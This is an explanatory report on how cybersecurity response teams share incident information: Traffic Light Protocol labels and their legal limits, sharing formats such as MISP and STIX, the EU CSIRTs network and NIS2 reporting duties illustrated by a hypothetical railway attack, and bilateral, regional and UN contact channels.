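When the manufacturer releases the patch, the company and the manufacturer agree to a CLEAR label, and team A publishes an advisory. Small businesses and households hear of the flaw for the first time and can install the patch, but attackers can also read the advisory.

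The TLP colour doesn't depend on how dangerous the problem is. In December 2021, BSI's *Kritische "Log4Shell" Schwachstelle in weit verbreiteter Protokollierungsbibliothek Log4j (CVE-2021-44228)* (2021) warned about a flaw in software that many other programs used. BSI rated the threat 4, or "red", but labelled the warning TLP:WHITE because it wanted everyone to read it.

### No secrecy law, no contract, no police

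TLP is for information that governments have not formally classified, although it looks a little like a government secrecy classification. BSI's *Merkblatt zum sicheren Informationsaustausch mit dem Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), Version 2.0* (2023) describes it this way, and US-CERT's leaflet excluded classified information. Hessen3C (2022), the cyber centre of the German state of Hesse, told its partners that the rules for classified documents still applied in full. Marking a report GREEN or RED does not change whether it is classified.

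FIRST did not design the TLP labels to set licensing terms or encryption rules, and even information marked CLEAR remains subject to copyright. CISA states that TLP is not legally binding, so the protocol alone does not amount to a contract.

Organisations can make the Traffic Light Protocol binding by writing it into an agreement. ENISA's 2009 guide includes a model confidentiality agreement that defines the four colours and makes AMBER the default. Under this agreement, a recipient must tell the originator immediately if information leaks and try to stop it spreading. The originator can seek a court order to prevent a breach, and the duties last for five years after a member leaves. BSI's 2017 rules also required participants to sign an undertaking. Their security requirements were stricter than FIRST's, and recipients normally had to encrypt RED and AMBER information when they stored or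 sent it, and lock away paper copies.

FIRST maintains the label definitions, but nobody enforces them worldwide. Whoever supplied the information punishes a breach, usually by sharing less with the offender. Under BSI's 2017 rules, someone who broke their commitment would then receive only WHITE information. Bavaria's IT security office can impose the same penalty on local authorities without warning, limiting them to information labelled CLEAR, which replaced WHITE (LSI, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, 2023).

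That can hurt a team that depends on others for its warnings, but it is a weak threat against a team with little to lose. It also works only if somebody traces the leak, and hundreds of people may have received the report by the time it appears on a website.

Software also leaks some reports by accident. LSI warns about security tools that automatically upload files to services such as VirusTotal, which checks them for malicious code and makes them available to paying customers. A local authority can therefore breach a label just by receiving an attachment. LSI advises local authorities to block uploads of files that contain "TLP:GREEN" or a stricter label, but to keep checking those files in other ways. Without those other checks, an attacker could presumably get malicious software through by writing "TLP:RED" on it.

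Laws on access to government information take precedence over the labels, and FIRST states that TLP is not intended to affect such laws in any country. If a journalist asks for a document marked AMBER, the agency therefore needs an exemption in the law itself to withhold it. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) committed US agencies to follow the labels on information that people share voluntarily, but only "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". The government had realised it needed to be clearer about how agencies handled such information, according to the White House's *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024).

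Legal duties to disclose can also override a label. A company that must report a breach to a regulator cannot refuse because the details are marked RED. The agency that receives the report may have its own duty to share it. CISA's guide cites a 2015 American law that protected companies that gave federal agencies certain technical data about threats, and required those agencies to share the data with one another. A company that sent such data to one agency as AMBER+STRICT could not count on it staying there. ENISA's model agreement requires a recipient to tell the originator, where the law allows, before giving information to a court or regulator that demands it.

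Data protection is a separate matter, because a report can contain personal data whatever its label. Serini (2024) examines how the bodies that share cyber information in Europe treat the personal and classified data in it.

### Permission to act

TLP controls who may see a server's address, but recipients also need to know whether they may block it. If a hundred networks block the address on the same afternoon, the criminals may notice, move to another server and wipe the old one before the police can copy it. Version 1.0 of TLP expressly did not cover restrictions on how recipients act on the information they receive.

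The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) uses the same colours as TLP to show what recipients may do with the information. Under PAP:RED, they may only do things that outsiders cannot detect, such as searching their own old logs. PAP:AMBER also lets them look up a reported address with an outside service. PAP:GREEN lets them block the address or connect to it, and PAP:WHITE, now often called PAP:CLEAR, removes all restrictions. The two protocols are independent, so a team could label an address TLP:GREEN and PAP:RED to have many colleagues search for it without outsiders noticing.

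FIRST's Information Exchange Policy (IEP) is more detailed. It covers how recipients handle and use information, whom they share it with and how they may license it. In Millar's example, an originator lets a recipient share a report throughout its company if the recipient first removes the victim's personal details. Another originator might allow sharing with the whole cybersecurity community, but require recipients to encrypt the report in transit and keep the source anonymous.

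FIRST released the first version in September 2016, mainly for communication between machines, according to Cybil Portal's *FIRST*. People can remember five labels but not dozens of combined conditions, which computers handle easily. However, both computers need to support the policy. Millar expected early adopters to be at a disadvantage because few other teams would be ready to use it with them, though he hoped it would eventually be widely adopted.

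### From email to machine-readable records

The simplest format is an encrypted email. FIRST asks senders to put the TLP label directly before the information and, ideally, in the subject line too. The usual ways of encrypting email leave the subject line readable, so it is a bad place for the victim's name. Email suits a sensitive or unusual case because the sender can explain what happened and how sure they are. It works less well for a list of 40,000 infected machines, which someone would have to copy into another program.

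Many teams use MISP, a free software platform, to label and format the reports they share. It began as the Malware Information Sharing Platform in Belgium's defence ministry in 2011, and the Luxembourg response team CIRCL now leads its development. Each organisation can run its own server and connect it to its partners' servers.

In MISP, an analyst creates an "event" for an attack and adds details such as a server's address or a file's hash as separate entries. Each entry has a type, a comment and a switch that shows whether security tools should search for it. MISP also compares new entries with existing ones, so a team may discover that a server in its case also appeared in someone else's earlier case.

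An event in MISP can carry a TLP label, which is a request to readers, and has a distribution setting, which controls which servers the software sends the event to. An analyst who marks an event AMBER but leaves the setting on "all communities" will distribute it too widely, even though the label is correct.

Teams that use different software need a common language. The most widely used is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). A companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), covers how one computer requests and receives STIX records from another. The standards body OASIS maintains both and has an agreement with FIRST to cooperate on them. ENISA recommended that Europe base a formal standard on them. STIX builds on existing formats. The normative references for version 2.0 include TLP 1.0 and standards for writing dates and unique identifiers.

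Here is roughly what team A's STIX record for one of the malicious domain names would contain.

| Field | Example | How the receiving computer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code that no other record has | To recognise updates and duplicates |
| Author | Team A | To decide how far to trust the record |
| Modified | 3 December 2026, 09:14:00 UTC | To keep only the newest version |
| Pattern | Domain name is "update-check.example" | To search for or block connections |
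| Valid until | 3 March 2027 | To stop searching when the record is out of date |
| Confidence | 85 out of 100 | To choose between blocking and merely raising an alarm |
| Marking | TLP:AMBER | To decide whether to forward it |

Linked records can also describe the malicious program, the criminal group and each sighting of the domain. A team that sees the domain in its own network can send back a sighting, so the author learns that the indicator is useful.

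Teams also need common names for types of incident, or one team's "hacking" will be another's "unauthorised access". European teams developed a shared list in the eCSIRT.net project in 2003, which a working group of TF-CSIRT and ENISA later turned into the Reference Security Incident Taxonomy. It has 11 broad classes, each divided into narrower types. The classes include malicious code, intrusions, fraud, and availability, which covers attacks that knock a service offline. Many analysts describe how attackers behave using ATT&CK, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE that gives each known technique a number. FIRST's Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.

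A shared list makes it easier to send a report to the right person, but it does not make national statistics comparable. In the router case, team B would record a command-and-control server, team C thousands of infected systems, and the manufacturer's national team a vulnerable product. All three would be using the taxonomy correctly, but adding up their figures would count one criminal campaign many times. Legally required reporting forms, such as those in the EU, also cover details like cause and impact that these categories leave out.

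The main gain from automation is speed. A hash that one team publishes can be in use on thousands of networks within minutes, without anyone retyping it. Computers are also good at removing duplicates and expired entries.

Mistakes in shared reports spread as quickly as correct information. If an analyst lists an IP address that a criminal's website shares with hundreds of innocent ones, every network that automatically blocks the address will block the innocent sites too. MISP has lists of well-known harmless addresses to catch some of these errors. Confidence scores also help, but teams differ in what they mean by a score of 85, and the score doesn't include the analyst's reasons for suspicion.

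The labels are awkward to use in software. FIRST designed TLP for people, and version 2.0 lets those who build automated exchanges decide how to use it in them. A program can read "AMBER", but it cannot easily determine whether a particular client needs to know something or who belongs to a community. Labels are also harder to change once they are built into software. CISA moved its documents to TLP 2.0 on 1 November 2022, but its automated feed of indicators stayed on version 1.0. One copy of CISA's announcement gives March 2023 as the date for the feed to change, while CISA (2022), the version on the agency's website, gives October 2024, so the change was apparently delayed by 19 months.

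In the meantime, systems that supported only the old labels had no equivalent for AMBER+STRICT. Converting it to plain AMBER would have let recipients pass the information to their clients, which the originator had ruled out. Teams can avoid the problem for the most sensitive reports, labelled RED, by sharing them by word of mouth, as New Zealand's national team still advises in most cases.

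## How does the EU's CSIRTs network work?

The EU's CSIRTs network is established by law, unlike FIRST and TF-CSIRT, which teams join voluntarily. Every member state must designate at least one response team, give it adequate resources and make sure it cooperates with the others. The same law requires organisations in important sectors to report serious incidents, which gives the teams information to share. The law is much less strict about what a team must then tell teams in other countries.

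### From NIS to NIS2

The EU created the network in 2016 through the NIS Directive, a set of requirements for the security of network and information systems that each member state had to write into its own law. The teams have gathered in the network since 2017, according to *The EU CSIRTs Network*, a page by the French national team, CERT-FR. ENISA says the directive's reporting rules took effect in 2018 for operators of essential services in sectors such as energy, transport, finance and health.

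The network has little power over its members. *Chapter III Cooperation* (2016), the part of the first directive that covered the network, let the teams discuss a team's capabilities and preparedness only if that team asked. NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), replaced that directive and kept this condition. It also lets experts from other states review a country's arrangements, but only if that country volunteers.

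NIS2 covers more sectors than its predecessor. It applies to medium-sized and larger organisations in those sectors, and to some organisations of any size, such as telecoms providers and central government bodies. It entered into force on 16 January 2023. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026) gives 17 October 2024 as the deadline for national laws. Some governments missed it. In February 2026, Austria still expected its new rules to take effect later that year (CERT.at, *Incident Reporting*, 2026). Governments may also set stricter rules than NIS2 requires, so companies' duties can differ between countries.

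### Members, an observer and a secretariat

CERT-FR's undated list of the network's members has 39 teams. Of these, 38 come from the 27 member states, and the other is CERT-EU, which serves the EU's own institutions. Eight countries have more than one team, including Austria, Luxembourg and Poland with three each. The role of chair follows the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. Three countries that hold the presidency in succession share the role for 18 months.

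Unlike FIRST, NIS2 requires a team to be available at all times, offer several ways to contact it, and have backup systems and workspace.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and can take governments to court for breaking them, is only an observer in the network. That may make it easier for a team to admit a problem to the others, although the Commission's representatives can still hear what the team says.

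ENISA provides the secretariat. It runs the network's secure communication tools, manages access to them, helps write reports, and contacts manufacturers and security researchers about particular flaws. The teams exchange messages daily and hold three plenary meetings a year, which in 2025 took place in Brussels, Kraków and Copenhagen. If a flaw or an incident calls for closer contact, the network can switch at once to a more intensive "cooperation mode".

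ENISA's *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* (2026) puts the network's use of its platforms at 81.3%, against a target of 60%. This figure does not measure how much information the teams shared or whether it helped. The ENISA department that houses the network's secretariat had 15 posts, but absences and part-time work reduced them to the equivalent of 11.3 full-time staff, who also ran international relations and a programme for security companies. ENISA concluded that the secretariat needed more staff, preferably people with operational links to the member states.

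### A railway reports an attack

Suppose a freight railway based in country A discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers have encrypted the computers it uses to schedule trains. The railway also runs trains in country B. The attackers got in through a remote-maintenance product that several companies in country C also use, though nobody has attacked those companies yet.

The railway first has to decide whether the incident is "significant". Under Article 23 of NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, either severe disruption to the organisation's services or financial loss for it, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. The railway therefore cannot wait to see how bad the damage gets before it reports. But the words "severe" and "considerable" leave room for judgement. NIS2 required the Commission to define the test more precisely for certain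 digital businesses, such as cloud providers and online marketplaces, and allowed it to do so for other organisations.

An attack that stops trains in two countries clearly passes the test. These steps then follow, along with some that the railway or the authorities can choose to take.

| Step | Who takes it | Deadline | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Railway | Within 24 hours of becoming aware, so by 9 a.m. on Tuesday | Duty |
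| First feedback to the railway | Team A or the regulator | Without undue delay, and if possible within 24 hours of the warning | Duty |
| Incident notification | Railway | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, so by 9 a.m. on Thursday | Duty |
| Intermediate report | Railway | None fixed | Duty if team A or the regulator asks |
| Final report | Railway | Within a month of submitting the notification | Duty |
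| Notice to other affected states and ENISA | Team A, the regulator or the contact point | Without undue delay | Duty "where appropriate" |
| Anonymised summary to ENISA | Country A's contact point | Every three months | Duty |
| Technical details for unaffected states | Team A | None | Choice |
| Warning to the public | Team A or the regulator | None | Choice, after consulting the railway |
| Report of a near miss or minor incident | Any organisation | None | Choice |

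The early warning can be very short. The railway has to indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The second answer lets team A start looking for counterparts abroad on Tuesday, long before anyone understands the attack. NIS2 also introduced a duty for team A to give the railway feedback, which should include advice on limiting the damage if the railway wants it. This feedback goes some way towards preventing the "black hole" that Brownlee and Guttman warned about.

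Thursday's notification adds a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any indicators of compromise the railway has found, which other teams can use immediately. The final report covers what happened, the probable cause, the measures the railway has taken and the effects across borders. If the railway is still dealing with the attack when the final report is due, it sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of finishing its response.

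In some states, the railway reports to a regulator instead of the response team, and the regulator must forward the notification to the team when it arrives. The railway may worry that a regulator will use the report against it. Under NIS2, the act of reporting must not itself increase the railway's liability, but the railway could still be liable for poor security that let the attackers in.

Galvão and colleagues summarise research by Busetti and Scanni, who found that incident reporting helps to prompt a rapid response and may improve policy. However, limited capacity and reluctance to report can hinder learning. A legal deadline can reduce this reluctance, but it doesn't help a team with too few people to read the reports.

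### What must country A tell the others?

Because the incident affects country B, country A must inform country B and ENISA. The notice can come from team A, the regulator or the single point of contact, an office each state names to deal with the authorities of other states. The notice must include the kind of information the railway reported, while protecting the railway's security and commercial interests and keeping its information confidential. Team A can also have the contact point forward the railway's notifications to its counterpart in country B.

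Country C could gain more from a warning than country B, because its companies still have time to disconnect the maintenance product. But the duty to inform covers other affected states, and country C hasn't been affected yet. Team A would probably tell the whole network anyway, since one of the network's listed tasks is exchanging information about incidents, threats and vulnerabilities. However, the directive sets no deadline for sharing this information and doesn't specify which details team A must include.

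The Council of the EU's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) describes this everyday exchange as voluntary. NIS2 does require states to ensure that their teams cooperate effectively. Each team must also help another on request, but only as far as its capacity and competence allow. States may withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential national security interests.

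The legal duty therefore weakens at each step. The railway must tell team A by fixed deadlines. Country A must tell country B "where appropriate", which leaves it some discretion, and telling country C is largely up to team A. Teams in FIRST also decide what to send to whom, but no EU-wide rule requires victims to report to them within a day.

The flaw in the maintenance product is handled through a separate process. Each state names one of its teams as a coordinator for vulnerabilities, and anyone who finds a flaw can report it to that team, even anonymously. The coordinator can act as an intermediary between the finder and the manufacturer and negotiate when to disclose the flaw. If the flaw could seriously affect organisations in several states, the coordinators work together through the network, again "where appropriate". ENISA opened a public European database of known vulnerabilities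 in 2025, as NIS2 required.

NIS2 also encourages voluntary reports. An organisation can tell its national team about a near miss, such as an attack it stopped in time. The team handles voluntary reports the same way as compulsory ones, though it may deal with the compulsory ones first. Reporting voluntarily must not create new obligations for the organisation. Governments must also enable companies to exchange information directly with one another.

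### Can anyone use the combined statistics?

The quarterly summaries are meant to give ENISA a picture of the whole EU. ENISA presents its findings to the network every six months and publishes anonymised totals through CIRAS. Otmar Lendl, who works at CERT.at, one of Austria's teams, was unimpressed by the figures he saw at a network meeting.

Some of Lendl's complaints concern presentation, such as a chart that puts bars for whole years next to bars for single quarters. His more serious complaints concern the data. For the first eight years, the chart shows only incidents in a sector called "other", which he believes were reported under separate telecoms rules. Reports from the sectors that the NIS Directive covered do not appear until 2020. Countries then switched to NIS2 at different times, so any jump in reporting that the new rules caused is spread over more than two years and hard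 to see.

In 2025, malicious actions overtook system failures as a cause of reported incidents, after years in which system failures had been far more common. Attacks may have increased that much. But in Lendl's Austrian data, voluntary reports contain a much higher share of malicious activity than compulsory ones, so a rise in voluntary reporting could produce the same shift without any rise in attacks. The published figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

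Lendl also suspects that countries count differently. He heard from a mid-sized member state that it reported even fewer incidents than Austria. If a small state sets a low threshold, or persuades its companies to report minor problems, its numbers could outweigh those of larger states. He proposes adjusting the totals for population, comparing the ratio of significant to other incidents across countries, and counting the months from when NIS2 took effect in each country. Until that is done, CERT.at does not consider the figures "fit for decision making".

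His evidence on uneven counting is partly hearsay, and he presents it as a question to investigate. Outsiders cannot easily answer that question because each state's figures are confidential. Team B can still use one good report immediately to block a server's address, even if nobody knows how many such attacks Europe had that year.

States have become more willing to help with ENISA's joint assessment of threats, which combines their information with the agency's own. According to ENISA, 24 member states contributed in 2025, up from 11 the year before. They rated the quality of the agency's threat reports 3.5 out of 5 on average. ENISA aims for 80% of states to rate them above 4.

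### From technicians to ministers

The CSIRTs network is for technical specialists. If the railway attack left ports full of undelivered fuel, someone else would have to decide which deliveries came first, what to tell the public and whether to blame a foreign government. NIS2 therefore provides for a second network, EU-CyCLONe (the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network). Its members are the national authorities that manage cyber crises, and ENISA is its secretariat too. The Commission is normally an observer, but becomes a full member when a large-scale incident seriously affects sectors covered by NIS2, or is likely to.

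The Cyber Blueprint sets out how the two networks and the ministers should work together. The Council adopted it on 6 June 2025 to replace a version from 2017, and because it is a recommendation, states are not bound to follow it. It defines a large-scale incident as one that causes more disruption than a member state can handle, or that has a significant impact on at least two member states. The second condition is fairly easy to meet, so the railway attack could qualify even if both countries were coping well. A cyber crisis is a large-scale incident that has escalated until it stops the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously endangers public safety.

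At the technical level, team A shares what it knows with the CSIRTs network, and the teams analyse the malicious software together to find the cause and a remedy. The network combines the national reports into one and advises EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident may be large-scale.

EU-CyCLONe works at the operational level, between the specialists and the politicians. It works out the consequences of an incident, such as which industries will run short of supplies, proposes measures to limit them and briefs the Council. A country can also ask for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security companies under contract. Under the Blueprint, the companies should start work within 24 hours of the request.

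The Council handles the political level, where ministers can ask for briefings and decide on a diplomatic response. In the most serious cases, the country holding the Council presidency can activate the EU's general crisis arrangements, which also cover non-cyber emergencies. The presidency can then call the main participants to a round table while the two networks continue their own work.

Each member state remains primarily responsible for incidents on its own territory. The Blueprint only encourages a team that learns of a significant incident to share it. Each network decides for itself when to activate. This lets the specialists work on a dangerous flaw without waiting for the crisis managers, but the crisis managers then depend on the specialists to tell them when a technical problem is becoming a crisis.

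The two networks held their first joint online exercise only in 2025. Later that year, under the Danish presidency, officials rehearsed the political level of the response for the first time, and ENISA designed Cyber Europe 2026, a much larger exercise, to test the Blueprint as well. The Council of the EU also gave EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on a common scale of severity, which should reflect how many organisations an incident affects, how important they are, and the financial and political damage. Without a common scale, one government may treat an incident as routine when another considers it an emergency. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose a set of secure communication tools that work together, and the institutions and networks have a further year to agree on them.

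### The changes under way in 2026

The common templates are further along than the other reforms to reporting. The member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed on them on 26 May 2026 at a meeting of the NIS Cooperation Group, which deals with policy under the NIS2 directive. The European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) says the Commission plans to make them mandatory in every member state through an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the directive lets it adopt.

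Templates should make it easier for team B to read a report that a company filed in country A, and for ENISA to add up the answers. They solve only part of Lendl's problem, because two countries can use the same form and still disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report.

A second change would let companies file all their reports in one place. If the attackers also stole railway staff's personal data, the railway would have to report under data protection law as well as NIS2, and banks have further rules. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sums up the principle as "report once, share many". The reports would go to the recipients named in each existing law, so the entry point would save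 companies work but would not in itself require states to share more with one another.

Governments wanted to change the plan. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated a joint paper on it, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Italy favoured an approach that included harmonising the notification rules themselves, according to its written comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). It had worked out its position with France, Germany and the Netherlands.

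The member states agreed on a negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes negotiations with the European Parliament as the next stage. The single entry point is therefore still a proposal, and companies must keep reporting under each law separately.

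ENISA may get a larger role. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amending NIS2 and revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law that sets out the agency's tasks. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, says the package aims to improve cooperation between member states mainly by strengthening ENISA's operational mandate. Besides supporting exchanges between others, as it does now, the agency would take an active part in the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe and help build shared stores of information. It would need more staff with operational experience, and ENISA says it is already short of them. The Parliament and the Council must both approve the changes.

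ENISA will in any case receive more information directly. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. These reports are to go through a platform that ENISA was building, with a launch deadline of 11 September 2026. In the railway case, the maker of the maintenance product would have to report the flaw there, so the news could reach other countries even if team A told nobody.

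The planned cross-border alert system is meant to spot attacks before a victim reports them. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which the EU adopted in December 2024, national monitoring centres from at least three member states can sign an agreement to form a Cross-Border Cyber Hub to exchange data and develop detection tools together. A hub that learns of a possible large-scale incident should pass the relevant information to the member states and the Commission through the two existing networks without undue delay. The system was still being developed in 2025. That year, ENISA held sessions between the hubs and the CSIRTs network, and its guidelines on making their systems work together were validated.

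## What passes through bilateral, regional and UN channels?

The EU's rules cover 27 states, so a European team that needs help from Japan, Brazil or Tonga has to use other channels. It can contact a team it already works with, go through a regional network or contact a fellow member of FIRST. Since May 2024 it has also been able to look up an official contact in a United Nations directory.

### Is the sensitive material really bilateral?

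People who work in incident response often say that the most sensitive information passes between just two teams, and there are practical reasons to believe them. A sender with one recipient knows who will read the report, can agree special terms for a single case, and knows where to start looking if the report leaks. A report to 30 teams has to be safe for the least trusted of them to read, so the sender will probably remove the victim's name and anything that shows how it discovered the attack.

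Dominioni and Hinkel support this view. They found that two national teams usually cooperate directly when their states already trust each other, and that this work is often operational, such as rapid and confidential exchange. They base this partly on interviews and surveys with 12 national teams, including those of Japan, Russia and the Bahamas. Slayton and Clarke's history, which ends in 2005, also supports it.

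Neither study counts how many reports went through each channel. Such a count would be hard to make, because researchers can't find reports that two teams have kept secret. The claim also covers only sensitive material. Automated feeds from sinkhole operators and non-profits must carry far more records than any pair of teams sends by hand, and most of those records are lists of infected machines.

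A few direct exchanges have become public because the governments involved wanted to talk about them. Tonga told a UN meeting in July 2026 that partners it already knew had helped quickly after an attack on its health system the year before. Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a machine-made transcript. Canada said at the same session that when it hosted football's 2026 World Cup with Mexico and the United States, its cyber agency helped coordinate information sharing with the other two countries' teams.

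### What two teams put in writing

Two teams that expect to work together often sign a memorandum of understanding, a short document that records what each side intends to do. It is usually not legally binding. Albania's cyber authority has signed memoranda with the national teams of Kosovo, North Macedonia and Romania, according to EU Cyber Direct, a project on cyber diplomacy.

A typical memorandum between two teams starts with its scope. The teams might agree to exchange warnings, indicators of compromise and advice on fixing flaws, and perhaps to train each other's staff. They would normally leave out evidence for criminal trials, which police and courts exchange under separate treaties.

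The memorandum also lists each team's contact office, emergency number and keys for encrypted messages. These details help when staff leave, and Dominioni and Hinkel list staff turnover among the causes of low trust between national teams. If the only person team A knows in team B leaves, team A can at least look up which office to call.

The confidentiality clause usually commits the recipient to respect the sender's labels. It can also settle other questions in advance, such as whether the recipient may show the sender's reports to its own ministries.

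A memorandum usually leaves each side free to decide what it sends. A team that discovers a break-in at one of its own country's ministries and doesn't tell the other side has not broken the agreement. The memorandum still helps an analyst on night duty, who can share a report under terms that the head of the team has already approved. But a badly written one can delay sharing. Dominioni and Hinkel mention long procedures set by mutual agreements as one reason that teams are slow to answer requests from abroad.

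The number of memoranda of understanding is a poor measure of cooperation, because some pairs of teams exchange reports every week without one, and governments sometimes sign them to mark a ministerial visit.

### What allies publish together

The closest cyber partnership that outsiders can observe is among the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of what they share is secret, but they also publish joint advisories that describe a threat and explain how to find and stop it. Other countries' agencies often sign these advisories too.

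On 27 August 2025, agencies from the five countries and eight others, including Japan, Germany and Poland, published an advisory on hackers working for the Chinese state. The hackers had broken into telecoms companies around the world, mostly through their routers. The advisory listed the publicly known flaws they had exploited, the changes they had made to routers to keep their access, and the IP addresses they had used. Some of the addresses dated from August 2021, and the agencies told readers to check them before blocking any.

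An advisory like this takes time to produce. One agency usually writes a draft based on its own cases, and the others add what they have seen. Each agency then has to get the text approved in its own country. A victim may object to details that would identify it, and an intelligence service to details that would show the hackers how it was watching them. Diplomats or ministers usually also have to approve any accusation against a foreign government. Once everyone agrees, the agencies publish the advisory on the same day under all their names.

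By the time allied agencies publish an advisory, they have presumably been exchanging the underlying evidence in private for some time. The advisory includes only what they are willing to let the attackers read. A telephone company outside the alliance can use it to search old records for the same addresses, but it is no substitute for an early warning. It is also weak evidence of how well the allies share, since outsiders cannot compare what the agencies published with what they knew.

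An advisory is more persuasive when several agencies sign it. A company that might suspect one government of political motives has less reason to doubt 13 governments. Each agency can also send the text to its own constituency in the local language, with a local phone number.

### Neighbours' networks

Most regions have a network of response teams, and some countries belong to more than one. Malaysia, for example, takes part in both APCERT and OIC-CERT.

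| Network | Who belongs | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| APCERT | Response teams in the Asia-Pacific region | Contact points for emergencies and a yearly drill; Japan's JPCERT/CC acts as secretariat |
| CSIRTAmericas | Government teams from members of the Organization of American States (OAS) | A platform for alerts and technical data, with training and exercises; the OAS runs it |
| AfricaCERT | Response teams in Africa | Training, drills and help in finding the right team |
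| OIC-CERT | Teams from members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, in Africa, Asia and the Middle East | A yearly drill and training; a Malaysian agency acts as secretariat |

The drills test whether the phone numbers work as well as whether the analysts are any good.

None of the four can make a member report an incident, which is the main difference from the EU. Members share because they want to, or because they hope for something in return later. OAS states nevertheless cooperate fairly routinely. Uruguay told the UN meeting that it named technical contacts to the OAS in 2018, has kept them up to date since, and exchanges indicators of compromise through the Americas network.

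Some smaller groupings have more formal arrangements. Ghana said the Economic Community of West African States has a directive on building confidence in cyberspace, which sets up diplomatic and technical contacts in each country and arrangements for sharing information. Southern African states have a regional body of response teams, with Malawi as vice-chair. The Philippines reported progress in getting a regional CERT for South East Asia into operation. These governments were describing their own work to other governments, so they had reason to present it well, and none gave figures on how much the members share.

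The Pacific shows most clearly why a small state might depend on its neighbours. Nauru explained that the same few officials often handle its cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy, according to the United Nations transcript of the previous day's debate. They cannot maintain separate relationships with a hundred foreign teams. Through the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network, or PaCSON, they work with the region's other responders "week in and week out". Kiribati, which had recently hosted a PaCSON gathering, said that whether a country like itself faces an incident alone or with help depends on such channels.

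Governments can help each other by sending people as well as information. Australia has a programme, Cyber RAPID, for assisting Pacific countries after an incident. Vanuatu pointed out that the region's governments already exchange offers of aid within hours of a cyclone, and suggested that they could build on that practice.

A regional network is limited, however, because attackers choose servers without regard to geography. A team in Tonga may need a server taken offline in a country that no Pacific government deals with.

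### A directory for states that have never spoken

The UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory is meant for cases like that. It began as a diplomatic project, and governments call it a confidence-building measure, a Cold War term for steps that make one state less likely to misread another's actions. If an attack on a power station appears to come from a neighbouring country, a quick call may establish that criminals have merely rented a server there.

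UN experts first mentioned national contacts for such crises in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026). States agreed to create it in 2022, settled how it would work a year later, and launched it on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. Russia told the UN meeting that the number had reached 125 by July 2026, which is about two-thirds of the UN's members. Since 145 states had a national CSIRT in August 2025, at least 20 countries with a team were still missing from the directory.

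In July 2026, some governments that had warmly praised the directory had not finished joining it. Kiribati was still completing its entry, and Nauru had promised to register.

A state can list a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. Draft rules in a letter from the chair of the UN working group, OEWG (2023), let the state name an institution or a particular person, with a telephone number, an email address and the languages the contact speaks. The entries are on a password-protected website, which private companies cannot use to look up contacts. Governments request access through their missions in New York. According to Dominioni, states were also wary of a proposal for companies to have their own contacts, although companies run much of the infrastructure that attackers target.

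Suppose team A traces a server used by criminals to a country it has never dealt with. It finds the country's technical contact in the directory and emails the same details it would send any other foreign team. It would be sensible to add how urgent the matter is, how far the contact may share the information, and a number to call back. The contact may ignore all of this because the directory is voluntary.

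States have not agreed on a standard form for such requests. The UN's disarmament office, which runs the directory, circulated an example in March 2025. Thailand found it useful but wanted it to include urgency and confidentiality. Russia thought it could work for diplomats, but that technical contacts needed more precise data. Singapore preferred to let states use the directory flexibly for a while before settling on forms and procedures. Côte d'Ivoire wanted any form to be simple enough for an emergency. A form with many fields gives the recipient more to work with, but it is slower to fill in and harder for a small team to complete.

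The disarmament office checks the entries with "ping" tests, in which it emails every contact and asks them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It ran the first test in June 2024. The tests can reveal email addresses that no longer work, but a contact who replies may still lack the authority to act and not know whom to call.

Exercises test more of the process. The disarmament office held the first in March 2025 with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*, contacts could take part online or in person, and the exercise aimed to show them how to use the directory and to clarify their roles. Canada expected a second in the autumn of 2026.

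Russia, which takes credit for proposing the directory, was unusually frank about the directory's faults at the July meeting. It said that some states had listed people or bodies with no authority to cooperate on incidents, and that some technical contacts were "dead" or not always available. Russia wanted the disarmament office to tell states the results of the ping tests so that they could correct the entries. It also complained that certain governments ignored its requests for political reasons. Russia is not a neutral source on that last point, but its practical complaints are plausible because each government fills in its own entries.

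Other states worried more about receiving too many messages. The Pacific countries asked everyone to use the directory proportionately and purposefully, because the same small teams that handle requests also defend their networks. Australia warned against overwhelming contacts or expecting too much of them. The United Kingdom said a state might reasonably decide not to use the directory if an attack was clearly part of another government's deliberate campaign.

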